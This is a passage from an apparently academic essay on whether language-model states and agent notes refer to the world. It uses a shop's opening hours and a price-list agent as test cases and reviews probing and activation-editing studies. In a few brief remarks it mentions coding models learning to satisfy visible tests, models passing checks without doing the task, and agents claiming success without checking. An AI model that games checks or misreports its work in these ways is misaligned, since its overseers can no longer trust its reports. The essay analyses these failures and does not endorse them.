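- *Communicative grounding* is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects words with a store of knowledge, such as a database of medical rules.

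They argue that only referential grounding answers the question about meaning, because each of the others connects one representation with another. If the word "football" leads to a stored image of a pitch, we still have to ask what makes the image about pitches. Similarly, a model that looks up the shop in a database has only moved the problem to the database. (They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license.)

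They set two conditions for referential grounding, both taken from the teleosemantic theories described earlier. First, the state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and the system must use that information. Second, the state must have been selected for carrying that information, which allows it to be wrong. Text meets the first condition fairly easily. The second is harder to meet because a language model learns by predicting the next word, and success at that seems to depend only on words.

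### Where a function could come from

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish what a model does directly, predicting words, from what it may achieve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Their main argument concerns the training after a model has learned to predict text. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. If the raters prefer true answers, training preserves internal states that help the model give them. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so these states acquire the function of tracking the world.

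Such a model can have states about the world without being right every time. For example, a state selected for tracking opening times can be about opening times even when it is wrong about a particular shop.

Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher, objects that this later training is a fairly marginal procedure. He argues that models are already impressive without it, so it would be odd if it made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness is a separate matter, since very simple organisms can have states about the world and a complicated system might have none. That seems right, but raters almost certainly never saw an answer about this particular shop, which raises the question of whether the training covers it. The best reply is probably that training selects general ways of storing and using facts, much as evolution selected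 a frog's eye for detecting flies in general, not the particular fly in front of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where training emphasised accuracy.

Raters can also approve false answers. A rater who checks the answer against the shop's out-of-date website will keep rewarding "nine". The training then selects for agreement with whatever raters can look up. The same problem occurs when a coding model learns to satisfy the visible tests.

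Their second, more tentative argument is that predicting text may be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to write that a shop opens at nine than there are opening times. A model could memorise all the sentences, but it takes much less capacity to store the opening time once and use it to continue "doors open at", "open from" and "if you get there at half past eight, you will have to". Learning to predict therefore favours states that track the facts behind the sentences. They expect this to happen mainly where strict rules generate the text, as in records of games.

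Coelho Mollo and Millière have their own version of Swampman, a model whose randomly set parameters happen to match those of a fully trained model. They accept that none of its states would be about anything. In another of their cases, a model that has only learned to predict text ends up, by extraordinary luck, with the same parameters as a model that has also learned from raters. It would lack whatever grounding the other model got from the raters. Editing activations could not distinguish the two models in either case, because their parameters are the same.

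### Why a body is neither necessary nor sufficient

If ratings or prediction can supply the function, a system doesn't need a body to have grounded states. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a body isn't enough. Their example is SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks an instruction down into simple actions that other software carries out. The language model never learned from whether those actions succeeded, so connecting it to the robot didn't change what its states are about.

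Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that the states of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, are about the things in the pictures. They see no obvious pressure on CLIP to track anything beyond what the matching required. Vision-language-action models, by contrast, are trained in a way that selects for states that help a robot succeed at physical tasks. In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out these models as the most interesting recent cases.

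This shows that a function can come from something other than a body. Even if the function came from training long ago, the model would still need a current connection to the shop, such as a sensor, to keep its state up to date. If it received pictures from a camera pointed at the shop's door, for example, its input would change when the opening time did.

### Whose contact with the world is it?

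Harnad raises the same objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière as in his exchange with GPT-4, that indirect grounding has to build on direct grounding. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) adds that he and his colleagues found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A blind person can learn a lot about colour from conversation because many of the other words connect with that person's own experience, but a language model has no directly grounded words to start from.

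On this view, the uranium example fails because a person who has never seen uranium has still handled metal and felt heat. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they deny that it matters for reference.

Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, describes language models as "cheating" by using an enormous store of text written by people whose words are grounded. A reader who knows what shops and clocks are can still learn a shop's opening time from a model, as they could from a printed sign. This view explains well why the model's answer is useful, but it places the meaning entirely in the reader.

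Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, challenges the argument from ratings on its own terms. Theories of function became convincing through cases such as frogs. A frog whose eye responds to the wrong things goes hungry, so the animal that has the state is also the one that benefits or suffers from it. When people rate a language model, they are the ones in contact with the world, and they score its text by comparing it with their beliefs. According to Cojocariu, the model gets its connection to the world from them and is selected for producing text they approve of.

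Cojocariu's other objection is that a causal history differs from a present causal connection. If the fly goes away, the cell in the frog's eye stops signalling. Past fires helped shape a model's parameters, because people wrote about them, but no fire now controls anything in the model. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. To them, "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly vacuum, and storms bring dust instead of rain. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until the settlers have written enough new text and somebody trains a model on it.

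The objection about borrowing proves less than Cojocariu wants. A thermostat's function also comes from somebody else, since the thermostat gains nothing from a warm house. It also doesn't matter that only a score passes from the rater to the model, because only a current passes from the thermostat's strip to its controller. The score does need to depend on the shop, and it will if the rater walks past the shop before marking the answer. In that case, a slow feedback loop runs from the model through the rater to the shop and back for as long as training lasts.

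The objection about present connections is much stronger, because it identifies something the thermostat has and the model lacks. It also undermines Cojocariu's own conclusion that no evaluation in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language. The Mars case describes an evaluation in language that could do so, in which the world changes, the text stays the same, and someone asks the model a question.

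Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach a similar verdict by a more formal route. They compare what a well-informed person could conclude about a question h from reliable human sources, P_human(h), with what people would take the model's answer to mean, P_AI(h). The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

so that the model adds nothing the person could not have found. Suppose the sources state that the shop opens at nine and closes on Sundays. "It opens at nine" is sound, though incomplete. "It opens at nine and has a café" is a hallucination if no source mentions a café, even if there is one. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They succeed where people have already connected the words with the world and written down the results, and outside that range they have nothing to fall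 back on.

Under this definition, if every reliable source still gives nine for the shop after the change, the answer "nine" is both sound and false. Floridi and colleagues accept this result because they measure the model against human sources rather than against the world. Their measure is fair for a reference tool, but it can't show whether anything in the model tracks the shop.

They also deny that states tracking the world would be enough, because the tracking would depend on contact that people had already made with it. They don't think cameras and robots would help either, because these still process representations and lack the experience that people have. This standard is very demanding, since a nerve signal from the eye is not the coffee cup either. If experience makes the difference, the disagreement is about consciousness and no longer about whether a state depends on an outside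 interpreter.

Rhee takes a middle position, that models may have a derivative form of reference inherited from human language. Rhee also thinks that the image of a word hooking onto a thing is too simple. Even in other people, we can observe only a whole pattern of use. A speaker who refers to Paris can tell it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and draw the right conclusions. For the shop, the pattern would include telling it apart from its other branch and knowing that somebody who arrives at half past nine has missed nothing. A tester can therefore check more than one word. If she edits a model's state from "nine" to "ten", its advice to the person arriving at half past nine should change too.

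### Board positions, places and dates

Several experiments have made edits of this kind. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in the board game Othello, given only a list of the earlier moves. They could read the positions of the discs from the model's activations. When they edited the activations to change a disc, the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the model can't simply have been recalling games from its training.

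In a follow-up that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite as evidence, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the model encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Changing a disc's encoding from "yours" to "mine" again changed the predicted moves to match.

These edits meet the second and third steps of the thermostat test unusually well, but the first step is harder to interpret. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so nobody can change the board without changing the text, and the text can't go out of date. That makes Othello a simple setting in which to look for internal states, but it also removes the difficulty that the shop presents.

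In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for states about the real world in Llama 2, a family of language models trained on text. They gave the models names of places and trained linear probes to estimate latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. Other probes estimated dates, for example of historical figures and news headlines. The probes worked well on names they had not been trained on, so the models had learned from text alone roughly where places are and when things happened. However, a probe shows only a correlation between the activations and the locations or dates. The places and events were also favourable cases again, because cities don't move and past events keep their dates, so old text about them stays true.

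### From a scene to a word

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how a model learns to connect words with scenes during training. They used transcripts of adults talking with children, which include notes on what is happening in the room. They gave every word two unrelated codes, one for its use in scene descriptions and another for its use in speech. To the model, "book" in a scene description and "book" in speech were as different as any two words, so it had to learn that they go together.

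The test compares how surprised the model is by a word in two settings. Surprisal is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the word. After a scene in which a child asks for a new book, and the spoken words "I love this", the model should find "book" less surprising than if the child had asked for a toy. The gain is

G = average surprisal with the wrong object − surprisal with the right object

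Wu and colleagues tested 100 nouns, each in ten sentence frames and against the other 99 as wrong objects. The gain grew throughout training in two types of network, including the transformers that most language models use. How often a noun's two codes had occurred together explained the gain quite well early in training, but less and less later. An older type of network, the LSTM, showed almost no gain.

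The researchers then looked for the parts responsible. Transformers contain attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads collected information at the word for the object in the scene. Others, called aggregate heads, carried it from there to the position where the model predicted the spoken word. The researchers switched off each kind in turn by setting its output to zero, and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of other heads.

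| What they switched off in the fully trained 12-layer model | Surprisal | Surprisal with random heads off instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.77 | – |
| Heads that collect information | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 4.76 |

Disabling the aggregate heads made the right word roughly half as likely. Disabling the collecting heads did no harm, possibly because the simple scenes contained little to collect. With photographs in place of the written scenes, disabling the aggregate heads again raised surprisal more than disabling random heads did.

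So the model learned a route from the scene to the word and relied on it. But switching off a head only removes information, so the experiment can't show whether the model would say "toy" if someone changed the state from book to toy. The scene in the main experiment was also text, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this version can be seen as a study of how a model binds one symbol to another. Floridi and colleagues make the same objection to the photographs. The objection is weaker there, because a camera records what is in front of it without anyone having to describe it. But the photographs were still chosen in advance, and the model's predictions couldn't affect what it received next.

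### Changing the colour in a container

More recently, *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (Yang, 2026) edited the states of Qwen3-4B, an existing language model with 36 layers. Its inputs were short texts in which somebody empties a container or fills it with something red, blue, green or yellow, so the model had to keep track of the current contents. At layer 28, a probe identified the contents from the model's activations 83% of the time, compared with 21% for a control probe trained on random labels.

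One of Yang's two questions about these states was whether the model used them. To find out, Yang replaced the activation at the last word of a text with one that corresponded to different contents. Yang then measured how far the model's next-word scores shifted towards the new contents, compared with a control edit.

The other question was whether each action changed the state in a regular way. If h is the activation before an action, Yang fitted a simple rule for each action a,

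A_a(h) = W_a h + b_a

and then tried it on containers that had played no part in the fitting. The error is the distance between the rule's prediction and the activation the model actually reached, divided by the distance the activation moved. An error of 0 is perfect, and a rule that predicts no change at all scores 1. Yang also applied the rules for two actions one after the other, as if filling a container with red and then with blue.

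| Layer | Effect of the edit on the scores | Error after one action | Error after two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 28 | 2.3 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 36 | about 4.4 | 0.55 | not tested |

An effect of 2.3 multiplies the odds of the new contents against the old by about ten, and an effect of 4.4 multiplies them by about eighty. The edits at layers 4 and 16 had no detectable effect. The results held in three sets of 160 text pairs each.

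Editing therefore had no effect in the early layers, where actions changed the activations most regularly. This may be because these layers mostly reflect the wording. In texts where the last colour mentioned was not the current one, a probe at layer 4 identified the right contents only about 26% of the time, barely better than its control. Yang's other checks were inconclusive.

At layer 28 the edits worked, but the rules did not chain together. For two actions, applying only the second action's rule gave a smaller error (0.69) than applying both rules in sequence. This is not very surprising, because filling a container with blue makes its earlier contents irrelevant. But a single rule fitted directly to the pair of actions did much better (0.44), so the final activation was more predictable than chaining the rules made it seem.

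Yang ran the same procedure on an artificial system known to follow such rules, and the errors were practically zero, so the test can be passed. However, Yang examined only one language model, only the last word of each text, and mainly simple rules. The model might track the containers in activations at other words, or through more complicated updates.

The result shows that a state can guide an answer without being part of anything like a working model of the situation. A tester who saw only the edits at layer 28 might have assumed that the model could work out what happens next in the story from the edited state. As with Othello, the containers existed only in the text, so the experiment tests how a state affects an answer but not how well it tracks anything outside the text.

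### The shop again

We can now take the shop through the five steps:

1. When the shop changes its hours and the text stays the same, the state doesn't move. A different opening time before training would have led to a different state, so the state does depend on the shop's past hours.
2. If a tester edits the state from "nine" to "ten", the answer should change, judging by the experiments with containers and board positions.
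3. The new answer would suit a shop that opens at ten. She should also check the advice to somebody arriving at half past nine.
4. When she stops editing, the model's parameters produce "nine" again. The edit had made the state correct, and releasing it makes the state wrong.
5. While the state lags, the answers are worse than those of a model trained on text from after the change.

The fifth result counts in the model's favour because, by Flint's measure, the loss shows that the model had built up knowledge of the old hours. But we have to score the answers by whether they are true, because the change of hours would not affect the score if we only checked whether they match the training text.

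The fourth step gives the clearest contrast with the thermostat. After the tester lets go, the thermostat's reading returns to the temperature of the room, while the model's state returns to what people wrote in the past. In this respect, the model's state is like the cleaning robot's "done" mark, which the robot's route restored whether or not the floor was clean.

| Standard | Is the state about when the shop opens? |
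|---|---|
| Correlation | Yes, but more weakly every year |
| Specific fit | Only in part: the model's other facts about the shop narrow down which shop it could be, but moving the model to a new town changes none of them |
| Function | Yes for Coelho Mollo and Millière, and the state is now false; no for Cojocariu |
| Full sensorimotor capacity | No, because the model can't find the shop or try the door |
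| Unity of explanation | Doubtful: the opening time unites many different answers, but so does what people wrote about it, and after the change only the writing still fits |
| The five-step test | Yes for the hours when people wrote the text, no for the hours now |

Whether the model's state is now false depends partly on what function we take it to have. It is false if its function is to give the current opening time, but still correct if its function is only to preserve what was true when people wrote the text. The first reading fits what raters reward and what customers want, since someone who asks when the shop opens is planning to go there.

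A customer who comes back from the locked door can tell the model that the shop now opens at ten. The model will probably use the new time for the rest of the conversation, including in its advice about half past nine. The customer briefly closes the loop by acting as the model's sensor. But if the customer had gone to the wrong branch, the same message would change the model's state just as much, and the model could only check it by asking another question.

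## A language model that acts through tools

A language-model agent is a language model that issues commands and reads their results in a loop. The commands may go to a browser, a calendar or a command line, where users control a computer by typing. With a browser, for example, the model can check a shop's website to see whether the shop is open, without waiting for a customer to report a locked door.

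### One turn of the loop

The model itself still only produces text. A separate program, the runtime, picks out the commands in that text and carries them out. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to raise every price in a price list by 10%. One turn of the loop has four stages:

1. The model reads its context, which is all the text it can draw on at that moment. This includes the shopkeeper's request and the results of earlier commands.
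2. It writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one that multiplies every price in the file by 1.1.
3. The runtime carries out the command, and the file on the disk changes.
4. The runtime adds the result to the context, and the next turn begins.

If the result is an error message, the model can try a different command, so this is a feedback loop.

A thermostat's controller gets new readings automatically, but an agent gets information about the price list only if it opens the file. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, so an agent that writes "the file is saved" after running one may have no more information about the file than McCarthy's heating controller had about the stuck valve. Whether the loop includes the file therefore depends on which commands the model writes.

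A tester could look for states about the price list in three places:

- *Activations.* The context and the model's fixed parameters determine these, so they carry nothing from one turn to the next that the context doesn't also carry.
- *Written reasoning.* The model produces this text before a command. The runtime may keep it for later turns or delete it.
- *Notes.* The agent can save these to the disk, where they outlast the context.

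A note and the price list may be two files in the same folder. The note counts as an internal state, and the price list as its referent, because of how the agent uses them.

### The note and the price list

Suppose version 1 of the list prices a kettle at €100. The agent raises the prices, raising the kettle to €110, and writes in its notes that the list is at version 2. While it works on something else, a colleague restores version 1. The agent then has to email the list to a customer.

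The tester first checks whether the agent opens the file before attaching it. If it doesn't, the customer gets the old prices. If it does, it finds the kettle at €100 and, unlike a thermostat, can choose how to respond. It could raise the prices again, but asking may be better because the colleague may have had a good reason to restore the old ones.

In a second trial, the tester leaves the file at version 2 and changes the note to say that the list is still at version 1. An agent that relies on its note will raise the prices again, and the kettle will cost €121 (100 × 1.1 × 1.1). An agent that opens the file first will leave the prices alone and correct the note.

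| Note | File | Agent that relies on its note | Agent that opens the file first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | Version 2 | Sends the list | Sends the list |
| Version 2 | Version 1 | Sends the old prices | Restores version 2 or asks |
| Version 1 | Version 2 | Raises the prices twice | Corrects the note and sends the list |
| Version 1 | Version 1 | Raises the prices and sends the list | Raises the prices and sends the list |

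The two agents differ only when the note and the file disagree, which rarely happens in normal use. The agent that raises the prices twice passes the second and third steps of the thermostat test, since its action would have been right if the note had been true. It fails the fourth because nothing corrects the note when it disagrees with the file.

The result can mislead a tester in several ways. The original command may still be in the context, and the agent might then ignore the altered note because the command also records the change. The tester can avoid this by starting a new session in which the agent has only its notes. The runtime might also open every file automatically before an email goes out, in which case the runtime produced the correction. Finally, the agent sees only the text that a command returns, so if that text is an old stored copy of the file, the agent will be wrong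 in the same way as a thermostat with a lamp beside it. A second command that shows when the file last changed could reveal the problem.

### The cost of checking

An agent could reopen every file before every action, but each check uses up a step. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, studied this trade-off in three simulated worlds, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In one world, the agent used tools that depended on one another and whose condition could change. In the two spatial worlds, objects moved, locks changed, and routes opened and closed. The agent kept a list of beliefs about its world and could use a step to find out the true value of one of them. At the end of each run, the researchers measured the share of the agent's beliefs that were true.

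Their method gives each belief a priority

ρ = c + d + s + u

where c is how important the belief is to the task, d is how much the next action depends on it, s is how long ago the agent last checked it, and u is how unsure of it the agent says it is. The agent checks the belief with the highest priority, provided that this exceeds a threshold and the agent has checks left. Just before the email, the belief about the price list would score highly on c and d. It would probably score low on u, because the agent had made the change itself.

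With this method, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were true at the end of the tool tasks, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. In the spatial worlds, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. These comparisons show that choosing checks well helps, but they don't show that checking is better than not checking. In a separate spatial comparison, agents that never checked finished with 38.7% of their beliefs true, compared with 35.2% for agents that checked what they were least sure of.

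The reason for the gain on the tool tasks is also unclear. The researchers counted no checks on those tasks that corrected a wrong belief, and they attribute the zero count to limitations in their scoring.

Leaving out u raised the share of true beliefs on the tool tasks to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. The agent with the most accurate beliefs isn't always the most useful one, because an agent that uses eight of its 20 steps for checks has only 12 left for the work.

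Song and Cai also prove that an agent can't find the mistakes it is confident about by checking only the beliefs it is unsure of. If ten beliefs are wrong and the agent is confident about six of them, it will find at most four this way. The note about the price list could easily be one of the six.

### The belief-action gap

Checking the file helps only if the agent acts on what it finds. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested this with an agent whose information could not go out of date. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. Researchers can study its activations because anyone can download its parameters. The model had to move through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, it received the current grid, with its position marked, and a statement of whether it had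 the key, but no record of earlier moves. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions.

For each decision, they estimated the model's belief, q(s), which gives a probability for each possible state s of the game. They used probes that read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also estimated the value, g(s), that the model seemed to place on each state. They inferred this from its moves, assuming that it tends to choose moves that lead to states it values more.

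If T(s, a) is the state that follows when the model makes move a in state s, the expected value of the move is

Q(a) = Σ q(s) g(T(s, a))

where the sum runs over all the possible states. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available move minus that of the move the model made:

R = max Q(a′) − Q(a)

Suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the model is in one cell and a 20% chance that it is in another. Moving up leads to a state worth 5 from the first cell and 1 from the second, so its expected value is 4.2. Moving right leads to states worth 2 and 4, so its expected value is 2.4. If the model moves right, the gap between the best expected value and that of its chosen move is 1.8. If it moves up, the gap is zero even if it was in the second cell, because the error was in its belief and not in its choice.

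The researchers also calculated how much the model would gain by knowing its state for certain. In this example, it could then expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, a gain of 0.6.

One experiment tested what reasoning contributes by comparing the model's usual moves with those it made when it had to answer directly from the grid, without reasoning first.

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
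| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state for certain | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe names the exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is at most one step away | 95.5% | 60.8% |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better, although the beliefs had become vaguer. The vagueness may come more from the probes than from the model. The probes read only the last three tokens before the move, where the model may have been encoding its choice more than its position. The grid was still in the context, where the model could use it.

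Part of the fall in the gap could come from the fitting. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, and moves look more consistent when the values fit them better. In states not used for fitting, the values predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The evidence that the model often had information it didn't act on is better. In a related test with four rooms, the same method could learn to pick the best move from the activations 96.0% of the time, but it predicted the move the model actually made only 45.4% of the time. In three cases from the main grid, the model walked into a wall even though, when the researchers asked it separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. (The separate question may have prompted the model to work out something it had not used when it chose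 the move.)

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. It typically settled on its final move about halfway through. In the runs where they also asked about its surroundings, its preferred move changed 682 times. Its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. Most of these changes therefore didn't come from correcting a mistake about the walls, the key or the door.

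### Transplanting the reasoning

Next, the researchers gave the model the grid from one decision followed by the beginning of its reasoning from another, in which it had made a different move. When they forced it to choose immediately, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the grid. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning had almost no effect.

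Adding one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move could also make it switch. The model switched every time if it had been giving its original move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations for up to the last 12 tokens of reasoning had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations for those tokens with ones from another decision made the model switch to that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

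These results don't show that the text guides the model and the activations don't. The transplanted reasoning could run to hundreds of tokens and changed the activations at every one, while the edits changed them at 12 tokens at most. The researchers chose where to edit because the activations there showed how settled the model's choice was, not which move it would choose. They also had no edit known to work on this model for comparison. In Yang's experiment with containers, edits to late layers of another model did change its answers.

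The reasoning text passes the second step of the thermostat test, but the most worrying result for grounding is that the model followed the transplanted reasoning even though the correct grid was in the same context. However, the model had to answer at once, so it couldn't recheck the grid, and nobody carried out the moves. In an ordinary run, bad reasoning would last only one turn, because the next turn began with a fresh grid and no record of what the model had written. An agent that saves its conclusions in notes could carry bad reasoning into later turns.

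### Text, activations or the whole loop?

The note about the price list seems a good candidate for the grounded state. It lasts from one turn to the next, anyone can read it without a probe, and changing it can change what the agent does. But the words "version 2" do nothing until a model reads them, like an entry in Harnad's Chinese dictionary, except that here the reader is part of the system rather than an outside interpreter.

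If a tester edited the activations for one turn but left the note alone, the old behaviour would probably return on the next turn, because the model would read the note again and its activations would go back to matching it, whatever the file contained. This counts against calling the activations the grounded state instead, even though the note affects the agent's commands only through them.

A third possibility is that the grounded state is the whole loop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language-model agent as a predictive core attached to an engineered runtime, and argues that the boundary between them creates a bottleneck for control. The runtime determines how much of a long file reaches the model and when old results drop out of the context. If the line with the kettle's price never reaches the model, the model can't correct its note.

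This is a good reason to test the model and the runtime together, but the state that can be right or wrong about the price list is the note, not the whole loop. The rest of the loop determines whether the note is grounded. In the same way, a thermostat's reading is about the room because of what the strip, the controller and the heater do, but we don't say that the heater is about the room. Whether the same note is grounded can depend on whether the agent reopens the file before relying on it.

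### When a command starts working differently

An agent can know exactly what a file contains and still be wrong about what its commands do. Suppose a save command used to take effect at once and now takes a minute. An agent that raises the prices in a file, saves it and immediately reopens it will see the old prices, conclude that the command failed and perhaps raise the prices again.

*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what systems retain about the effects of actions after they have finished learning: what each action directly changes, under what conditions, to what value and after what delay. One experiment used Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained probes on its activations for 12 families of procedures and tested them on six others. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each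 possible answer, so that always giving the most common answer earns no advantage.

| Test | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rules | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Same rules, with actions and states renamed | 0.847 | 0.875 |
| Changed delays | 0.583 | 0.250 |

This experiment shows that a probe can perform very well under familiar rules and fail when one of them changes. A tester who trusts a probe should therefore test it again after changing how the world responds to the agent. The experiment measured what probes could decode, not what Qwen did with the information, so it doesn't show that Qwen had information and used it badly, as the model that walked into a wall did.

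An agent may also be unable to tell a thing from a copy of it. Suppose a status line always displays the version of a price list file. When the agent saves the file, both change, but the agent would see the same thing if its command had changed the status line and the file had copied that. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the available data can't distinguish two such possibilities, no system that learns only from those data can reliably tell them apart, however powerful it is. The agent has to directly change only one of them, for example by editing the status line and checking whether the file changes too. The thermostat's tester needed a lamp for the same reason.

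An agent that discovers a changed rule should also keep the rules that still hold. In a test with simulated robots, after the effect of one motor was reversed, the learned model predicted the direction of that motor's effects correctly only 5.7% of the time. Retraining the part that makes the predictions raised this to 69.4% but more than doubled the error for effects that had not changed. Testing each motor in five situations and correcting only the one that had changed raised it to 94.8% without that damage. Similarly, an agent that finds that one note is false should correct that note without rewriting the rest.

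### Tomasello on feedback control

In *Agency and Intentionality*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) puts feedback control at the centre of agency. He points out that evolution can't prepare an organism for every situation it might meet. Instead, some organisms function as feedback control systems, which pursue goals, decide how best to do so in the present situation, and monitor whether their actions work.

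Tomasello's comparison with a thermostat comes from an earlier book, *The Evolution of Agency*. According to emptywheel's *Free Will Agency and Evolution* (2023), a blog post on the book, he holds that feedback control is the only kind of organisation that lets things control themselves, and that every attempt to build autonomous machines has used it. If so, machines don't lack feedback control in general, since even a thermostat has it.

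On this view, machines are more likely to lack the later stages. Tomasello (2025) argues in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* that AI research could benefit from studying how natural agents evolved. He describes a series of increasingly complex architectures on the evolutionary line to humans, who went on to form shared agencies that they coordinate through language. *Evolution of Agency M Tomasello*, a set of reading notes on his book, lists the stages as goal-directed vertebrates, intentional mammals, rational apes and socially normative humans.

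*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* makes a more direct case against language-model agents. It argues that brains are built for layered feedback control of a body and that prediction is a by-product, whereas developers first train a language model to predict text and then adapt it for control.

This order of development matters less now that developers also train models on tasks that involve tools, as Anthropic did with the coding tasks described earlier, and reward them for the outcome. On a theory of function, this training can select for states that track files as well as text, though a model may learn to pass the check without doing the task.

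Recent agents also do well at some jobs that depend on feedback, such as painting with a robot arm and operating a robot dog. General doubts about language-model agents now look out of date. For example, an article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, objected that nobody could yet trust one even to submit a grant proposal through a government website. The article also argued that joining modules for perception, planning and action doesn't guarantee robust behaviour, and that point is harder to dismiss. Natural agents stay coherent over long periods while balancing competing aims, and a few successful tasks don't test whether language-model agents can do the same.

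The weakest part of the language-model loop seems to be monitoring. In the butter delivery, Grok 4 had a goal and could choose actions, but it didn't wait to find out whether it had succeeded. A thermostat always compares its reading with its set point because the comparison is built into the mechanism, whereas checking is optional for an agent. With a small change to the software, an engineer can make checking compulsory, as it is in a thermostat, by having the runtime reopen each file after the agent changes it and add the contents to the context.

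Feedback doesn't make a system an agent in every sense. A table in *The Embodied Hijack* puts thermostats and large language models at the lowest of several levels of organisation, because neither maintains its own boundary or has any stake in continuing to exist. Bacteria are one level up. Giving a language model a command line wouldn't move it up to that level, but a note it writes could still be grounded, as a thermostat's reading could, without the system having anything at stake.

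### Whose loop is it?

In many uses of these agents, a person starts each task and repairs the errors. If the shopkeeper notices that the customer received the old prices and tells the agent to fix them, the shopkeeper, rather than the agent, may be connecting the agent's notes with the file.

Starting the task doesn't make the loop the shopkeeper's, just as setting a thermostat's dial doesn't make its loop the householder's. *Feedback is all you need*, from squishy.computer, notes that a thermostat can't change its own goal, and suggests thinking of it as part of a larger loop that includes us. The two loops control different things. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C, and the people in the house keep themselves comfortable by moving the dial.

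Repairing errors makes more of a difference, and a tester can measure that difference by removing the shopkeeper. Suppose the tester restores version 1 on 20 occasions. With the shopkeeper present, the right prices are back before an email goes out 18 times, leaving 2/20, or 0.1, of the changes uncorrected. With the shopkeeper away, the agent restores the right prices in time only six times, leaving 14/20, or 0.7, uncorrected. By Powers's test, the agent and the shopkeeper together control the price list well, but the agent alone barely controls it.

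The emails from the first trial would not show this. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires looking at both its architecture and its behaviour, and the same seems true here. The tester also needs to know which part of the loop the person supplies. A shopkeeper who says "the kettle is at the old price" acts as a sensor and leaves the agent to work out the repair, but one who opens the file and types in the new price replaces the agent's whole loop.

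Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe a person and a language model as forming a joint agency, which they call "midtended". This fits the first trial well, because neither the shopkeeper nor the agent would have done the job the same way alone. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, go further and argue that agency arises from social interactions rather than being a property of an individual, and that it can vary with the observer. They also warn that calling AI models agents can shift blame away from the companies that develop them.

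The number of corrections the agent makes on its own is the same for every observer, so a tester can measure it. That number doesn't determine who is responsible when a customer gets the wrong price, since the shopkeeper chose to let the agent send emails and the developers chose how its runtime checks files. The division of labour can also change without anyone deciding to change it. A shopkeeper who opens every file during the first week may stop after seeing no mistakes, and from then on a false note will stay uncorrected unless the agent opens the file itself.
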